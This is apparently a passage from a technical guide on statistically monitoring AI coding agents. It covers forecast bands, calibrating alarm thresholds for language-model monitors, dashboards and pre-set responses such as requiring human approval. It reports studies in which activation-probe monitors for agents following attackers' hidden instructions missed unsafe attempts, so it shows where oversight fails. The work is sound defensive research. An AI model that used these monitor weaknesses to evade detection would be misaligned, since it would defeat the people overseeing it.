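A reading of 84% is in the amber zone, so the company should look at causes, recent releases and the pattern of misses before changing the band. A green reading doesn't prove that the band is right, since a band with only 85% coverage gets a green reading nearly half the time.

Testing whether misses cluster helps a little. Lopez compared a test that only counts misses with Christoffersen's test, which also checks whether a miss makes another more likely the next day. Over 250 simulated days, a flawed model that used the last 500 returns as its forecast failed the first test 23% of the time and the second 33%, so both tests passed it in most runs.

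These benchmarks don't apply directly to ACI, which forces coverage toward the target. With γ = 0.05 and a typical calm level of 0.14, ACI can have at most 13 misses in the next 100 days. Sixteen misses would suggest an error in the software or the labels. Good coverage is weak evidence that a system is working, because adaptation can hide its failure.

### Alarm thresholds for language model monitors

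When a monitor gives each case a score, developers often summarize its performance with AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would follow an attacker's hidden instructions. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other versions, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases with safe attempts. The test was small, with two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

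AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a company uses only one, usually near the top of the range of safe scores. In another of Gao's experiments, a change in training lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but improved the alarm at the 10% setting, where detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so it shows only that AUROC and performance at a single threshold can move in opposite directions.

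Setting the threshold also requires enough independent safe cases. If a company sets it at the highest score among m safe cases, the chance that more than 5% of future safe cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. The company therefore needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no more than 5%, or 29 if it allows 10%. Gao had only 23 on one benchmark and so set no threshold. A dashboard should then show "not enough data", because otherwise zero alarms from a monitor without a threshold would look like success.

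Gao also stresses that the company should count false alarms per task. If a monitor checks a safe task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, and with twenty checks it is 64%. The company can avoid this by calibrating on the most suspicious score in each task. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count a safe language model output as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold.

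An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the steps an agent has taken so far to predict whether its run will fail. With thresholds set to limit false alarms to 10%, its monitor detected 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods detected 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the run ended. The 10% limit holds only on average over calibration sets, so the company should still measure its actual false alarm rate.

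Calibration can't make up for a weak score. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's mathematical reasoning and allowed about 30% false alarms, they detected over 90% of wrong solutions using a separate verifier model, but about half using the model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation.

### What to show beside each bound

A bound on a past rate and a forecast band should have separate panels, with dates that show which period each one covers. For the coding company on day 60, the two might look like this:

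| | Past incident rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of sessions with an incident, days 1 to 60 | Incidents among the 200 sessions audited on day 61 |
| Bound | 0.66% to 1.44% | 0 to 4 |
| Target coverage | 95%, for all days at once | 90% of days |
| Achieved coverage | Tested in simulations only | Held on 48 of 51 days |
| Width over the last month | Narrowing | Steady |
| Labels | 12,000 sessions, newest from today | 60 daily counts, newest from today |
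| Sampling fraction | 2% of sessions | 2% of sessions |
| Last reset | Launch | Launch |
| Assumption in force | The rate has not changed since launch | Tomorrow resembles the last 60 days |

The company can measure how often the forecast held because it learns each day's count. It never learns the true incident rate, so it can check the coverage of a rate bound only in simulations where it sets the rate itself.

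The dashboard should prominently display the age of the labels. Solozobov notes that the true label for a card payment may take days or weeks to arrive, and that clinical outcomes can take months or years. If only a tenth of last week's labels have arrived, the achieved coverage mostly describes an earlier period, so the dashboard should also show what share of recent cases still lacks a label.

An overall figure also may not show which users the errors affect. In Gao's test, one monitor's false alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. A company should report the rate and the number of cases for each such group, because rates for the smallest groups will vary most by chance.

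### Deciding in advance what to do

One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly. If staff choose the response after seeing the figures, they can find a reason to wait. Bank regulators set their responses in advance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision multiplies a bank's capital requirement by 1.50 for four or fewer misses, 1.70 for five and 2.00 for ten or more.

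A company that worries mainly about undetected harm should act on the upper limit of its rate bound. It should also require more evidence to relax a safeguard than to tighten one. Suppose the coding company will tolerate an incident rate of at most 2%. Its rules might be:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the ordinary seven-day interval exceeds 2% | Audit 400 sessions a day |
| The reference band "0 to 4" misses three days in a row | Require human approval for risky actions |
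| An anytime-valid upper limit, using only labels since the approval rule began, falls below 2% | Remove the approval rule |

If incident counts match their expected values, the extra audits start on the first day after the update. This rule also triggers on about one calm day in thirteen, so its response has to use few resources. Removing the approval rule takes much longer. If the rate has returned to 1%, the betting bound falls below 2% after about 14 days at 200 labels a day. The ordinary interval would fall below 2% after two days, but it isn't valid when people check it every morning.

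If human approval stops most incidents, a low incident rate doesn't show that the agent would be safe without it. When the company decides whether to remove the approval rule, it should therefore include in its incident count the harmful actions that approvers refused.

### Matching the method to the situation

The right method depends on how many labels the company has, how late they arrive, how stable conditions are and how much harm an incident can do.

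| Situation | Method | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompt labels, steady rate, one scheduled review | Ordinary interval | People act on it between reviews |
| Many prompt labels, steady rate, daily checks | Betting confidence sequence | A new sequence on recent labels gives a range that doesn't overlap the old one |
| Few labels, and a monitor that catches most incidents | Separate samples of flagged and unflagged sessions, with weights | One incident in the unflagged sample changes the estimate sharply |
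| Stable conditions, at least 60 prompt daily counts, forecast needed | Split conformal band | Three misses in a row, or an amber reading |
| Gradual drift, prompt labels | ACI with a modest step size, or DtACI | Frequent unlimited bands, or a fixed reference band that misses more and more |
| Model update on a known date | Fresh labels from the new version before release | Real sessions produce more misses than the test sessions did |
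| Labels arrive weeks late | ACI with one shared level, plus alarms on inputs | Late labels show misses while the input alarms stayed quiet |
| Bursts with identifiable causes | Separate background band, plus an estimate of how often bursts start | Misses continue after staff have removed the cause |
| Severe incidents, none seen so far | Rule of three, adjusted for the detection rate | The monitor misses staged incidents |
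| Severe incidents, abrupt change, no new labels yet | Band widened by judgment, with stricter safeguards | The first new counts fall outside it |
| Live alarms on a language model's output | Threshold calibrated on at least 59 independent safe tasks, for 5% false alarms | The share of safe tasks flagged exceeds the limit, or alarms come too late to act on |
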